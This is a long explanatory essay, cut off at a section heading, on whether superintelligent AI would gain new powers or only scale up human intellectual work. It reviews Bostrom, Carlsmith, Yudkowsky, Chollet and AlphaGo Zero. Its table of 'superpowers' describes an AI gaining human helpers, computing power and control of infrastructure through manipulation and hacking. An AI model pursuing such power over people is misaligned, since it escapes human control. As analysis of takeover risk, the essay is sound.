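# Is intelligence a superpower? Whether advanced AI brings new capabilities or changes the scale and cost of intellectual work

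## What is in dispute when intelligence is called a superpower

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual field. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about what such a system could do, and have given two broad answers. On the new-capabilities view, intelligence well above the human level would achieve things that no human group could, however organised. On the scale view, advanced AI does more of what people with tools and organisations already do, at a different speed, volume and cost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "superpower" for the abilities he expected a superintelligence to have, and the AI researcher François Chollet replied in a 2017 essay that intelligence is not a superpower.

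This disagreement is partly about facts, such as how much improved reasoning helps when experiments are slow and expensive. It is also partly about terms, because people who disagree about superintelligence often measure the machine against different things and mean different things by "intelligence".

### What the machine has to beat

I. J. Good, a statistician and colleague of Alan Turing, gave the classic definition of an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965): a "machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth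 century.

Good's standard compares the machine with one person at a time. A machine meets it by being a far better physicist than any physicist and a far better lawyer than any lawyer. It does not have to outdo a physics department, let alone the whole of physics. This affects Good's inference because large teams design modern computers, relying on specialised software and factories. A machine that beats every member of those teams individually may still fall short of what they do together. Many copies of the machine might close the gap, but the result would then depend on the number of copies as well as their intelligence.

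Whether an AI system's output looks superhuman or ordinary depends on whom it is compared with. A system that translated a thousand-page contract into forty languages overnight would be doing something no single person could do. But a team of forty translators could do it in months, an institution with several thousand translators might do it in days, and humanity as a whole translates far more than that every day.

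In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) used two standards. His "human baseline" is a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries. His "civilization baseline" is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. He reserved the term "strong superintelligence" for a system vastly above the civilization baseline, which is a much harder test than Good's. He fixed both baselines at 2014. Without a fixed date, humanity's tools would come to include AI, and no AI could then outdo "humanity with its tools".

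### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms:

- Speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working simulation of a human brain on a computer. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.
- Collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Bostrom imagined a planet with today's communication technology and a million times Earth's population.
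- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom explained it by analogy: its thinking would be at least as far above ours as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, compares these to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

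Speed and collective superintelligence fit the scale view fairly easily, because both consist of the kind of thinking people already do, with more hours or more people. Before electronic machines, organisations did large calculations in much this way, by dividing them among human computers, people whose job was to calculate by a set procedure. But the two forms are not interchangeable. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a person running at ten times normal speed needs a tenth of the time to find one fact on the internet, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Extra people help most when a task splits into parts that they can work on and check separately, and they have to put effort into communicating that a single fast mind avoids.

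The views differ on quality superintelligence. Bostrom thought it likely that some intellectual problems can be solved only by a superintelligence, and not by any number of unaided humans. Someone who holds the strong scale view has to deny this, or at least deny that such problems matter much for what happens in the world.

Accepting only the other two forms is also harder to defend than it looks. Bostrom argued that any form of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach". He added that a collective whose members became more and more tightly integrated might become a single mind of higher quality. A defender of the scale view who accepts the fast or collective form therefore has to explain why it would not lead to the higher-quality one. One possible explanation is that the necessary research is slow for reasons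 that thinking cannot fix.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom listed six strategically important tasks and said that a system which sufficiently excels at one of them has the corresponding superpower. He used tasks rather than test scores because, he wrote, even if we knew that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could actually do.

| Superpower | Skills involved | What a system could gain from it |
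|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving thinking | Higher intelligence for itself |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, even against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, rhetoric, persuasion | Human helpers; influence over states and organisations |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money, control of infrastructure |
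| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies | Military force, surveillance, space colonisation |
| Economic productivity | Any skilled intellectual work that earns money | Wealth, and what wealth buys |

People already do everything in the table. Governments plan, advertisers persuade, criminals break into computers and laboratories develop technology. "Super" refers to how well a system does these things, but the table does not specify whether the system must outperform a large human organisation or only one person. Bostrom allowed that a collective superintelligence with enough human-like minds might have the economic superpower but not the strategizing one. A supporter of the scale view could therefore also accept some of the superpowers in the table.

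The right-hand column needs separate attention. Whether skill at finding security flaws leads to control of infrastructure depends on how well other people have defended their systems.

### Intelligence, capability and power

A capability is what a system can do on a given kind of task. Power is the ability to change one's surroundings, and it depends on resources, authority and tools as well as on capability. An engineer may have the capability to design a sound bridge, but building it also takes money, steel, a construction crew and planning permission.

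Intelligence is harder to define, and the choice of definition can decide the dispute in advance. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) uses a similar definition, the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. Such definitions have the advantage of applying to animals and machines as well as people, and they do not require a mind to work the way ours does.

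They also make intelligence nearly the same as power by definition, since achieving a goal usually means changing something in one's surroundings. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts how its author offered a definition with this problem and was asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. The author conceded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Under a narrower definition, such as skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are clearly not the most intelligent.

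The requirement that an agent work "through the use of information" helps only a little, because a head of state who gives an order is using information. A better test is to compare two agents in the same circumstances, with the same money, tools and authority, and see how much more the cleverer one gets done. People call this difference the returns to intelligence, and it could be large in one field and close to nothing in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give an example that shows why the circumstances have to be equal. A server with a language model on it, left in a desert without a power source, achieves nothing, and it would be unfair to count that against the model's intelligence.

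In 2019, Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with and the experience it gets. If one person learns Portuguese in three months and another needs ten years to reach the same level, the first has shown more intelligence, though both can now do the same things. This definition implies nothing about power, so whether efficient learners gain control over their surroundings is an empirical question.

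Chollet's definition also separates intelligence from capability. A system might have a huge range of skills because its developers trained it on an enormous number of examples, yet still learn new ones slowly. It would be unintelligent in Chollet's sense, but we could infer little from that about its potential effect on the world. The two views are therefore easier to compare as claims about capability and power, whichever definition of intelligence one prefers.

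### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, reject the idea that machines pass humans on a single scale of intelligence, as phrases such as "well above the human level" suggest. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman performance in others, sometimes within the same field. They argue that there are very many possible goals and environments, and that any way of weighting them all into one number would be arbitrary.

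Suppose, for example, that a program scores 90 out of 100 in mathematics and 30 in handling physical objects, while a person scores 50 and 80. If the two skills count equally, the person has the higher average, 65 to 60. If mathematics counts three times as much, which is no more or less correct, the program has the higher average, 75 to 57.5.

Their argument applies to both enthusiasts and sceptics, because neither a brilliant result on an IQ test nor an absurd mistake on an easy task shows whether a machine has broad ability. They also predict from it that systems with a mixture of great strengths and real gaps are much more likely than a general superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything.

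Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence would be fatal to humanity, agree that intelligence is not a single quantity. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the book's website, also grants that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power. But they argue that people are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and that a similar gap could open between machines and people. *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, another page on the site, says that two siblings may be hard to rank if each is better at one thing, but that it would be silly to insist they are equal if one is better at two thousand things and the other at only one.

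The reply is right about ranking. In the made-up case above, a program that scored 90 in both subjects would be ahead of the person under any weighting, so "higher" can have a clear meaning without a single scale. But ranking higher doesn't settle how much power a system has, because the tasks in a real project depend on one another. If the one thing I still do better than my sister is run the laboratory equipment, and she needs laboratory results, she has to wait for me despite her two thousand advantages. An input that limits the result in this way, however much the other inputs grow, is a bottleneck. Neither side can work out from the nature of intelligence how many bottlenecks there are or how long a capable system would take to get round them, because the answers depend on the field of work.

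### Three grades of novelty

"AI will do new things" can mean at least three claims of very different strength.

Something AI does is new in cost if people already do it at a higher price. A traveller can point a phone at a Korean menu and get, for almost nothing, the translation an interpreter at the table could have given.

Something is new in practice if people could do it in principle, but never in the time or with the number of people available. Web search is an example. Patient readers could look through billions of pages for one phrase, but no library could hire enough of them to answer a question while the person asking waits.

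A capability is new in principle if no human group could achieve it, however large the group and however long it worked. There is no agreed example, because the dispute is about whether any such capabilities exist. The nearest familiar comparison is between chimpanzees and humans, since no troop of chimpanzees, however large, will ever plan a journey from a railway timetable.

Taken literally, this last grade would contain nothing new in principle, because a person with unlimited paper and time could carry out any computer program by hand and get the same answer as the machine. The category is useful only if the human group has to find the result by its own methods, without working through the machine's program.

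The new-capabilities view holds that advanced AI could do things humans could not do even in principle. The scale view holds that AI changes what intellectual work costs and what can be done in practice, which still allows for large effects. Bostrom noted that world population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and that on this basis alone humanity today could be said to approach superintelligence by the standards of that time. This larger population, connected by writing and printing, changed the planet.

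Many writers hold some mixture of the two views. Bostrom considered speed and numbers as well as quality, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect machines to far surpass people but allow for bottlenecks and plateaus along the way. One can consistently expect AI to make office work cheaper, run drug searches too large for any human staff, and produce a few mathematical ideas that no human community would ever have found.

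## The case that greater intelligence brings new powers

Nobody has observed a mind far above the human level, so people who expect one to have new powers argue from comparisons between species, between centuries, between human Go players and a program, and between brains and computers.

### Humans and chimpanzees

A chimpanzee's brain has much the same parts as a human's but is about a third of the size. The two species share about 95% of their genetic material, as Yudkowsky notes in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, a 2017 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yet humans have far more control over the world. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrates this control with Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, a vast open pit in Utah.

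Carlsmith attributes this control to a loose cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating and reasoning, which people combine with the culture and technology they inherit. He calls this cluster "intelligence" and explicitly does not define the word as the ability to achieve objectives, a definition that would make his argument circular.

The argument has four premises:

- People control their surroundings far more than chimpanzees do.
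- Better thinking is the main reason for the difference.
- Minds that think much better than people are possible.
- A further large improvement in thinking would bring a further large increase in control.

We can be fairly confident that better minds than ours are possible. Carlsmith points out that a human brain has about 100 billion neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second, runs on about 20 watts, and has to fit inside a skull. Machines do not share these limits, and they already beat people at some tasks.

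The other two claims about thinking are harder to defend, and Carlsmith himself calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". He observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, concludes that the smarter animal does not win in general. There seems to be one qualitative divide, between humans and all other animals. The post treats it as an open question whether there is a second divide above us.

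Timing is also a problem for this argument. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. For more than nine-tenths of that time, people had roughly modern brains but no cities, and no mines the size of Bingham Canyon. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), who study cultural evolution, reject the "myth of the heroic brain", the assumption that the processing power of individual brains explains human inventions. Other researchers credit knowledge that builds up over generations. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams writes in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter* that no individual could design even a kayak from scratch.

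Chimpanzees have also had a very long time to accumulate knowledge, but they have accumulated nothing comparable. To build up knowledge, a species needs brains that can learn a language, copy a long procedure accurately and teach it to the young. According to Harvard Magazine (2023), Henrich himself thinks that genetic and cultural change have been entwined for more than a million years, and that natural selection produced our capacity for culture. Long childhoods, for example, keep the brain easy to rewire while children learn what earlier generations found out. So a difference in brains is needed to explain why chimpanzees' power never grew, even if culture can explain why human power grew so late.

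The delay might also be much shorter for a machine, which could start from what people have already written. Carlsmith notes that artificial agents could form groups and develop their own technology.

This reply supports the claim that brains matter, but it does not show that still better brains would matter as much again. The human brain may have crossed a threshold that lets knowledge build up, with no further threshold above it. Yudkowsky offers some evidence for continuing returns. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection favours a bigger brain only when the reproductive benefit outweighs the extra energy use. Hominid brains grew for several million years, and he infers that the marginal returns to brain size were rising during that time. However, those returns were in surviving offspring, and the record stops at brains of our size, so it is weak evidence about how much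 control over the world far greater intelligence would bring.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees works better as a check on arguments that superhuman intelligence is impossible. Yudkowsky asks whether such an argument would also prove that humans could not greatly outperform chimpanzees. For example, the argument that a mind can achieve little because it always depends on its environment fails this test, since chimpanzees and humans both depend on their environments and humans still went to the Moon.

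### An air conditioner in 1517

Yudkowsky's second comparison is between people of different centuries. He imagines showing someone in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. A compressor squeezes a gas until it is hot, and the gas gives up its heat outdoors. The gas then expands, turns cold and absorbs heat from the room.

A person in 1517 would understand the wish for a cooler house and could suggest ways to get one. Arbital's online reference entry *Cognitive uncontainability*, which sets the example in the eleventh century, mentions running water from a nearby river over surfaces around the house. But the same person would not recognise an air conditioner as a solution until they saw it run, even if they had the full design, because it relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody had yet described. Yudkowsky calls this kind of gap "strong cognitive uncontainability".

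The example becomes an argument about AI if we add two premises. The first is that nature or human behaviour still contains useful regularities that we do not know. The second is that a much more intelligent system would find some of them well before we did. If both are true, we cannot show that such a system would fail at something by finding a flaw in every method we can think of, because it might use a method that we had missed or rejected.

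Most people would agree that we have more to learn about nature, but the step from knowledge to intelligence is weak. People in 2017 did not have better brains than people in 1517; they had the results of five centuries of work with pumps, thermometers and steam engines. A supporter of the scale view can therefore accept the whole example. By the grades of novelty set out earlier, the air conditioner was new only in practice, because human communities developed it by their own methods.

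Yudkowsky adds that a similar but much larger gap separates humans from chimpanzees. The two gaps also differ in kind, because an engineer could have taught a bright person in 1517 the necessary physics within a few weeks, whereas no one can teach it to a chimpanzee. We can't tell from this example which of the two we would resemble if faced with a superintelligence. If we resembled the person in 1517, the machine's methods would surprise us, but we could learn and use them.

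The argument also makes it harder to predict confidently what a greater intelligence could or could not do. If we could not recognise a strategy in advance, we also cannot know that one exists for a particular goal. We can rule out some strategies, since no amount of intelligence will produce an air conditioner that moves heat from a cool room to a hot street without a source of energy. Arbital's entry suggests that richer subjects leave more room for strategies we would not recognise, and contrasts the real world with tic-tac-toe, where a person can work out every line of play.

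### What AlphaGo Zero did in three days

Sceptics such as Chollet treat the fact that the cleverest people in history did not take over the world as evidence that a cleverer machine could not do so either. Yudkowsky replies that people differ from one another too little to support this inference. He compares them to cars of the same make and model whose engines differ slightly in size.

His reason comes from genetics. If a new mental ability needed ten separate parts, and half the population carried the genes for each part, only about one person in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024) would have all ten. That is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination strongly, so complex mental machinery has to be common to nearly everyone. On this account, even the mathematician John von Neumann had the same machinery as his neighbours, and his limits are weak evidence of the limits of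 minds with different machinery.

Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, as an example of performance outside the human range. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about 10¹⁷⁰, with roughly 250 possible moves at a typical turn, so no computer can check every line of play.

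Earlier versions of AlphaGo had begun by studying human games. AlphaGo Zero learned only by self-play, meaning that it played against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop with these steps:

1. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network starts with random settings, so at first both outputs are worthless.
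2. A search procedure uses the network to look ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations from the current position, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. How often the search tries each move gives a new set of probabilities, *π*, which is usually much better than *p*.
3. The program chooses a move using *π*, and then plays the other side in the same way until the game ends. The rules determine the winner, and the program records the result, *z*, as +1 or −1.
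4. Training adjusts the network to bring *p* closer to *π* and *v* closer to *z*. The improved network then guides the search in the next round of games.

The quantity that training tries to make small is

(*z* − *v*)² − *π*ᵀ log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The term (*z* − *v*)² penalises bad forecasts. If the network forecast 0.5 for a position and the player then lost, the penalty is (−1 − 0.5)² = 2.25, whereas a forecast of −0.5 would have given a penalty of 0.25. The term −*π*ᵀ log *p* penalises the network for giving low probability to moves that the search rated highly, and *c*‖*θ*‖² keeps the network's settings, *θ*, from growing large, which makes it less likely to merely memorise games.

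The loop works because looking ahead helps a weak player find better moves, and the network then learns to choose those moves without looking ahead. This search still adds a great deal of strength at the end of training. In the largest version, the network alone reached a rating of 3,055 and the network with search reached 5,185, on a scale where a gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about three games in four.

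AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. DeepMind had trained that version for several months. After 72 hours AlphaGo Zero beat it by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

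Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human experts. This network predicted professional moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. The researchers took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a qualitatively different way to play. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later tended to choose variations that nobody had known. It mastered "ladders", long chases that can run across the whole board, only late in its training, whereas human beginners learn about them early.

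This result disproves the general rule that the best human performance at a task is the limit of what is possible. The rule fails for groups as well as individuals, because human knowledge of Go came from a community that had worked on the game for thousands of years. It is less clear whether the program's new variations were beyond human reach in principle, since professionals might have found them in another thousand years of play.

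### Why Go suited self-play

Silver and colleagues list everything about Go that DeepMind built into the program: the complete rules, a scoring method that gives a definite result for any final position, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. The list is short, but the rules and the scoring method made an enormous difference.

A computer that has the complete rules of Go can work out exactly what follows from any move with very little computation. AlphaGo Zero ran about 1.6 trillion simulations in its three days of training, assuming an average game lasted 200 moves. The score determines who won, so no expert had to judge the games, and the program could correct itself millions of times without anyone waiting for an outcome or disputing it.

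A medical researcher has neither advantage. No computer can work out exactly what a new drug will do in a patient's body, so the researcher has to run a trial, which can take years. Even then, a drug may lengthen some lives while making others worse, and people have to decide whether that counts as success.

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their approach applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see everything. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, also describes the need for a perfect model or precise rules as a limitation. According to *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that the program benefited from human knowledge in its design and could not cope with variations of the game without more training. A human professional would still play well in a first game on a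 slightly larger board.

Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes MuZero, a DeepMind successor that learned to play without built-in rules. It still needed games it could practise repeatedly, with a clear result to learn from. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents QZero, which trained without search and reached a level comparable to the original AlphaGo's after five months on seven graphics processors. So self-play in Go does not depend on one algorithm, though AlphaGo Zero's training took only three days partly because of DeepMind's hardware, which included 64 graphics processors just to update its network.

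Silver and Hassabis of DeepMind (2017) suggested in *AlphaGo Zero* that techniques like AlphaGo Zero's might help with other "structured problems", such as protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. Yudkowsky went much further, seeing no strong reason why a general system could not surpass human understanding of reasoning and scientific investigation as AlphaGo Zero had surpassed human understanding of Go.

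### The advantages of digital minds

The comparison between brains and computers assumes that digital systems have certain physical advantages over brains, that these advantages grow with computing power, and that they improve what a system can achieve. It does not rely on success in any one game. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists six of these advantages. The right-hand column below shows whether each mainly increases the amount of thinking or improves its quality.

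| Advantage | What it allows | Quantity or quality |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Quantity |
| Internal processing speed | Longer chains of reasoning, or more of them side by side, in the same time | Mostly quantity |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more material in view at once; recalling large parts of the internet | Partly quality |
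| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while running | Quantity |
| Exact copying | Starting new copies that have all the original's memories | Quantity |
| Sharing of experience | Pooling what many copies learn, including the raw adjustments to their networks | Both |

Most of the list concerns quantity, and the differences in speed are large. Carlsmith, citing Bostrom's figures, notes that computer clocks run about ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that optical signals travel about a million times faster than signals in nerves. These ratios do not mean that a machine thinks a million times faster than a person, because a computer may need trillions of operations to write one paragraph. However, engineers can add hardware to a computer but not to a brain.

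Memory seems to be the advantage most likely to affect quality. Suppose a technique known only to specialists in fluid flow would solve a problem known only to specialists in cell biology. The two groups may never meet, and neither would know what to ask the other. A system that knew both subjects could notice the connection. It is hard to say how often such connections exist, or how often researchers would have found them anyway, for example at a conference.

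Shared learning could affect quality too. To pass on experience, people have to put it into words, and listeners have to interpret them. Identical AI systems can average the changes that experience makes to their networks, so that each copy learns from what all of them did. A thousand copies that pool their learning are closer to one surgeon with a thousand careers than to a thousand surgeons who talk to each other but keep separate skills. Genewein and colleagues caution that a learner who watches a recording of someone else's decisions can miss necessary information about cause and effect.

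A system does not automatically think better by thinking more. Genewein and colleagues point out that running more copies of a system does not make any copy more intelligent, although the copies together might achieve much more. They also say that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in practically every field beyond toy problems, including chess. Progress has come from searching more efficiently, with better starting assumptions and better ways to judge a half-finished line of thought. AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations per move would have been useless in a game with 10¹⁷⁰ positions if its network had not learned which moves to explore.

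High bandwidth may even be a disadvantage. The report discusses an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep, simplified models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that restriction might never need such models or develop the ability to form them. Training on human writing seems to have given current systems some of our abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is enough.

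Their own standard for superintelligence requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 30,000 experts, that means outperforming 300,000 person-years of skilled work. A single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies, so it could conceivably meet the standard through numbers and coordination, which is consistent with the scale view.

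### From closed games to open problems

These advantages support the new-capabilities view only if they carry over from games with fixed rules to problems without them. Yudkowsky thinks they will. He places AlphaGo Zero and humans on a continuum of learners that can handle wider and wider classes of problem, and he points out that human civilisation also taught itself, without outside help. He accepts that every learner needs some experience of a new problem but denies that it must need a lot.

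AlphaGo Zero is an awkward example for that last point, because it needed so many games. A professional who played one game every day for fifty years would play about 18,000, and the program played 4.9 million in its first three days. By Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, this was not an especially intelligent way to learn. It succeeded because a computer can play games of Go very quickly, but no laboratory can run 4.9 million clinical trials.

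Intelligence could get round this shortage of experience in two ways. A system might build simulations accurate enough to replace most experiments, so that medicine or engineering became more like Go. Or it might learn far more than people do from each experiment it ran. Genewein and colleagues see limits to both. Some processes, such as weather, living bodies and whole economies, may be too hard to simulate precisely enough, and the system would then have to wait for real experiments to run their course. There is also a theoretical limit to how much any learner can extract from a given set of observations. They still think it is hard to predict from these limits whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing.

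Some open problems are more like games than others. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and a programmer can test whether new code runs correctly, so mathematics and programming offer quick and fairly clear feedback. If Yudkowsky is right, AI should surpass human experts in these fields early. But success there would be weaker evidence about medicine or politics, where feedback is slow and people disagree about what counts as success. The most direct evidence for the new-capabilities view would be a system in such a field that, with the same data, money and number of experiments as a human research community, found something important that the community could not find even with ample time.

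## The case that power comes from tools and surroundings

When Chollet denied in 2017 that intelligence is a superpower, he was attacking the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. Yudkowsky answered his essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, passage by passage in the reply he wrote for MIRI. Chollet's argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

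1. A brain can solve problems only together with a body, an upbringing and an environment that suit it.
2. People with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power.
3. Most human problem-solving ability lies outside brains, in language, books, science and computers.
4. When one part of this wider system improves, the other parts hold it back.
5. Therefore a machine with a much better "brain" would not gain power to match, and could not quickly design something better than itself.

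Chollet's conclusion is weaker than it sounds. He wrote that exceptional intelligence does not on its own bring "proportionally exceptional power", but a less than proportional gain can still be enormous. If we could measure both, and power grew only with the square root of intelligence, a mind ten thousand times as intelligent as another would still have a hundred times the power.

### Bodies, upbringing and general problem-solving

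Chollet doubted that a newborn human brain would survive for long in the body of an octopus, because human brains come prepared for hands that grab and eyes that move with the head. He concluded that the intelligence of a human or an octopus is specialised for being that animal. On this view, improving the brain alone would achieve as little as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and changing nothing else.

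He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a proof that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Suppose a coin is flipped three times and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. After two heads, the third flip is equally likely to be heads or tails, so either guess will be right half the time.

The theorem is correct, but it averages over worlds in which the past tells us nothing about the future. Yudkowsky explains why this matters with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

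(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance that the next flip is heads, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 0.67. The rule adapts to a coin of any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance, which suits only one bias. A person is more general still, because someone who sees heads-tails-tails keep repeating will soon predict each flip with near certainty, while Laplace's rule settles at a one-third chance of heads. Yudkowsky clearly has the better argument here, since one problem-solver can be more general than another in the world we live in, even if none is completely general.

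He also has a reasonable answer to the octopus example. People learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never did, and they have walked on the Moon, where an octopus could not go. He leaves open whether the parts of the brain that control movement could adapt to eight arms, but he expects that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a control console.

Chollet's evidence about upbringing is more serious. He wrote that feral children, who grow up without human contact, cannot later acquire language or ordinary human behaviour, though he acknowledged that evidence is scarce. Yudkowsky compares this with sight. The brain's visual areas develop badly without visual input because light was reliably present during evolution, so there was no selection pressure to develop normally without it. Other people were reliably present too. This explains why a human child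 needs company, but it does not show that every possible mind would.

Chollet is right that a mind has to get a great deal from its surroundings, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about how long that takes. Yudkowsky asks why it would matter if an AI needed three days to learn to use an octopus body. He calls the step from "some experience is necessary" to "so much is necessary that progress will be slow" the fallacy of "bounded, therefore harmless". The same reasoning would imply that a supernova is harmless because its heat is finite.

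### People of exceptional IQ

Chollet bases his second premise on the observation that people with IQs far outside the normal range mostly live ordinary lives. If the brain mainly determined what a person could achieve, he argues, these people would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable, and would take over the world.

The theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, agreed with this part of Chollet's essay. He wrote that some individuals have profoundly influenced history, but typically not through intelligence alone. He mentioned William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and spent much of his adult life in minor clerical jobs. Barak also expected programs to reach the maximum score on IQ tests soon, but did not think this would tell us much about their effect on the world.

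Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose answer was von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. They are good examples of people who solved problems that others could not, but weaker examples of power. Einstein changed physics, yet he could not live safely in Germany after 1933.

Yudkowsky's better answer is that human brains are too alike for their differences to set a limit on other minds. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a blog post on the same puzzle, considers whether harmful mutations could explain why people vary. The gap between an average person and Einstein would then mostly reflect how many things had gone wrong with a shared design, and we could learn little from it about how hard the design is to improve. The post also raises the concern that mutations leave too much unexplained, since the distance from a mouse to an average person still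 looks far greater than that from an average person to Einstein.

Yudkowsky also asks how strongly the lives of brilliant people count as evidence. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a mind far beyond von Neumann's could gain extraordinary power. Suppose also that the chance of the cleverest people in history leading fairly normal lives is 95% if such a mind could gain that power and 99% if it could not. Learning that they did lead fairly normal lives should then raise our probability that such a mind could not gain that power from 50% to only about 51%.

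Chollet's argument depends on the first figure being much lower. He might argue that if power rose steeply with intelligence, we should see some of the effect even within the narrow human range. That is a fair point against anyone who expects each small increase in intelligence to bring a large increase in power. But the cleverest people had one body, one lifetime and the same hours in the day as everyone else, and many of them preferred mathematics to politics, so their lives are little evidence about a system that can run in thousands of copies.

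### Knowledge outside the brain

Chollet's third premise is the most persuasive as a description of people. A child with great potential born 10,000 years ago, he wrote, would probably have learned one language with fewer than 5,000 words, and would never have learned to read. The same child today can use mathematics, libraries and computers that billions of people have built. In Chollet's view, our brains are parts of a much larger thinking system, which will eventually create superhuman AI. No individual could do this alone, and he concluded that such an AI could not create a greater one alone either.

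That last step does not follow from the description. As Yudkowsky points out, it depends on the assumption that no single agent can get much further with a problem than the whole of civilisation has. IBM's computer Deep Blue had already provided a counterexample in 1997, when it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

Yudkowsky also cites *Kasparov versus the World*, a game that Kasparov won alone against thousands of people. They discussed their moves in an online forum, and four strong players led them. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine inefficiently, because speech carries so little information between them, and that beating a thousand people does not take a thousand times the thinking power of one person.

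The game is weaker evidence than it seems, because having thousands of people vote on each move is only one way to organise a group, and a poor one for a task that is hard to divide. Kasparov had also studied with coaches and read many published games, so he was himself drawing on much of the chess world's knowledge.

Yudkowsky asks why the dependence of human intelligence on tools should hold back an AI with a fast, direct connection to its own software tools. This is a good reply for books, databases and programming, which a machine can use at least as easily as we can, but it is less convincing for laboratories, mines and factories. On those, he answers that an agent able to design proteins to order could build its own biological machinery and would hardly need the rest of the economy. But somebody would have to make the first proteins for it, and its designs would have to work without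 long rounds of testing. He and Chollet disagree about whether intelligence can do that much.

### When other parts of the system hold back progress

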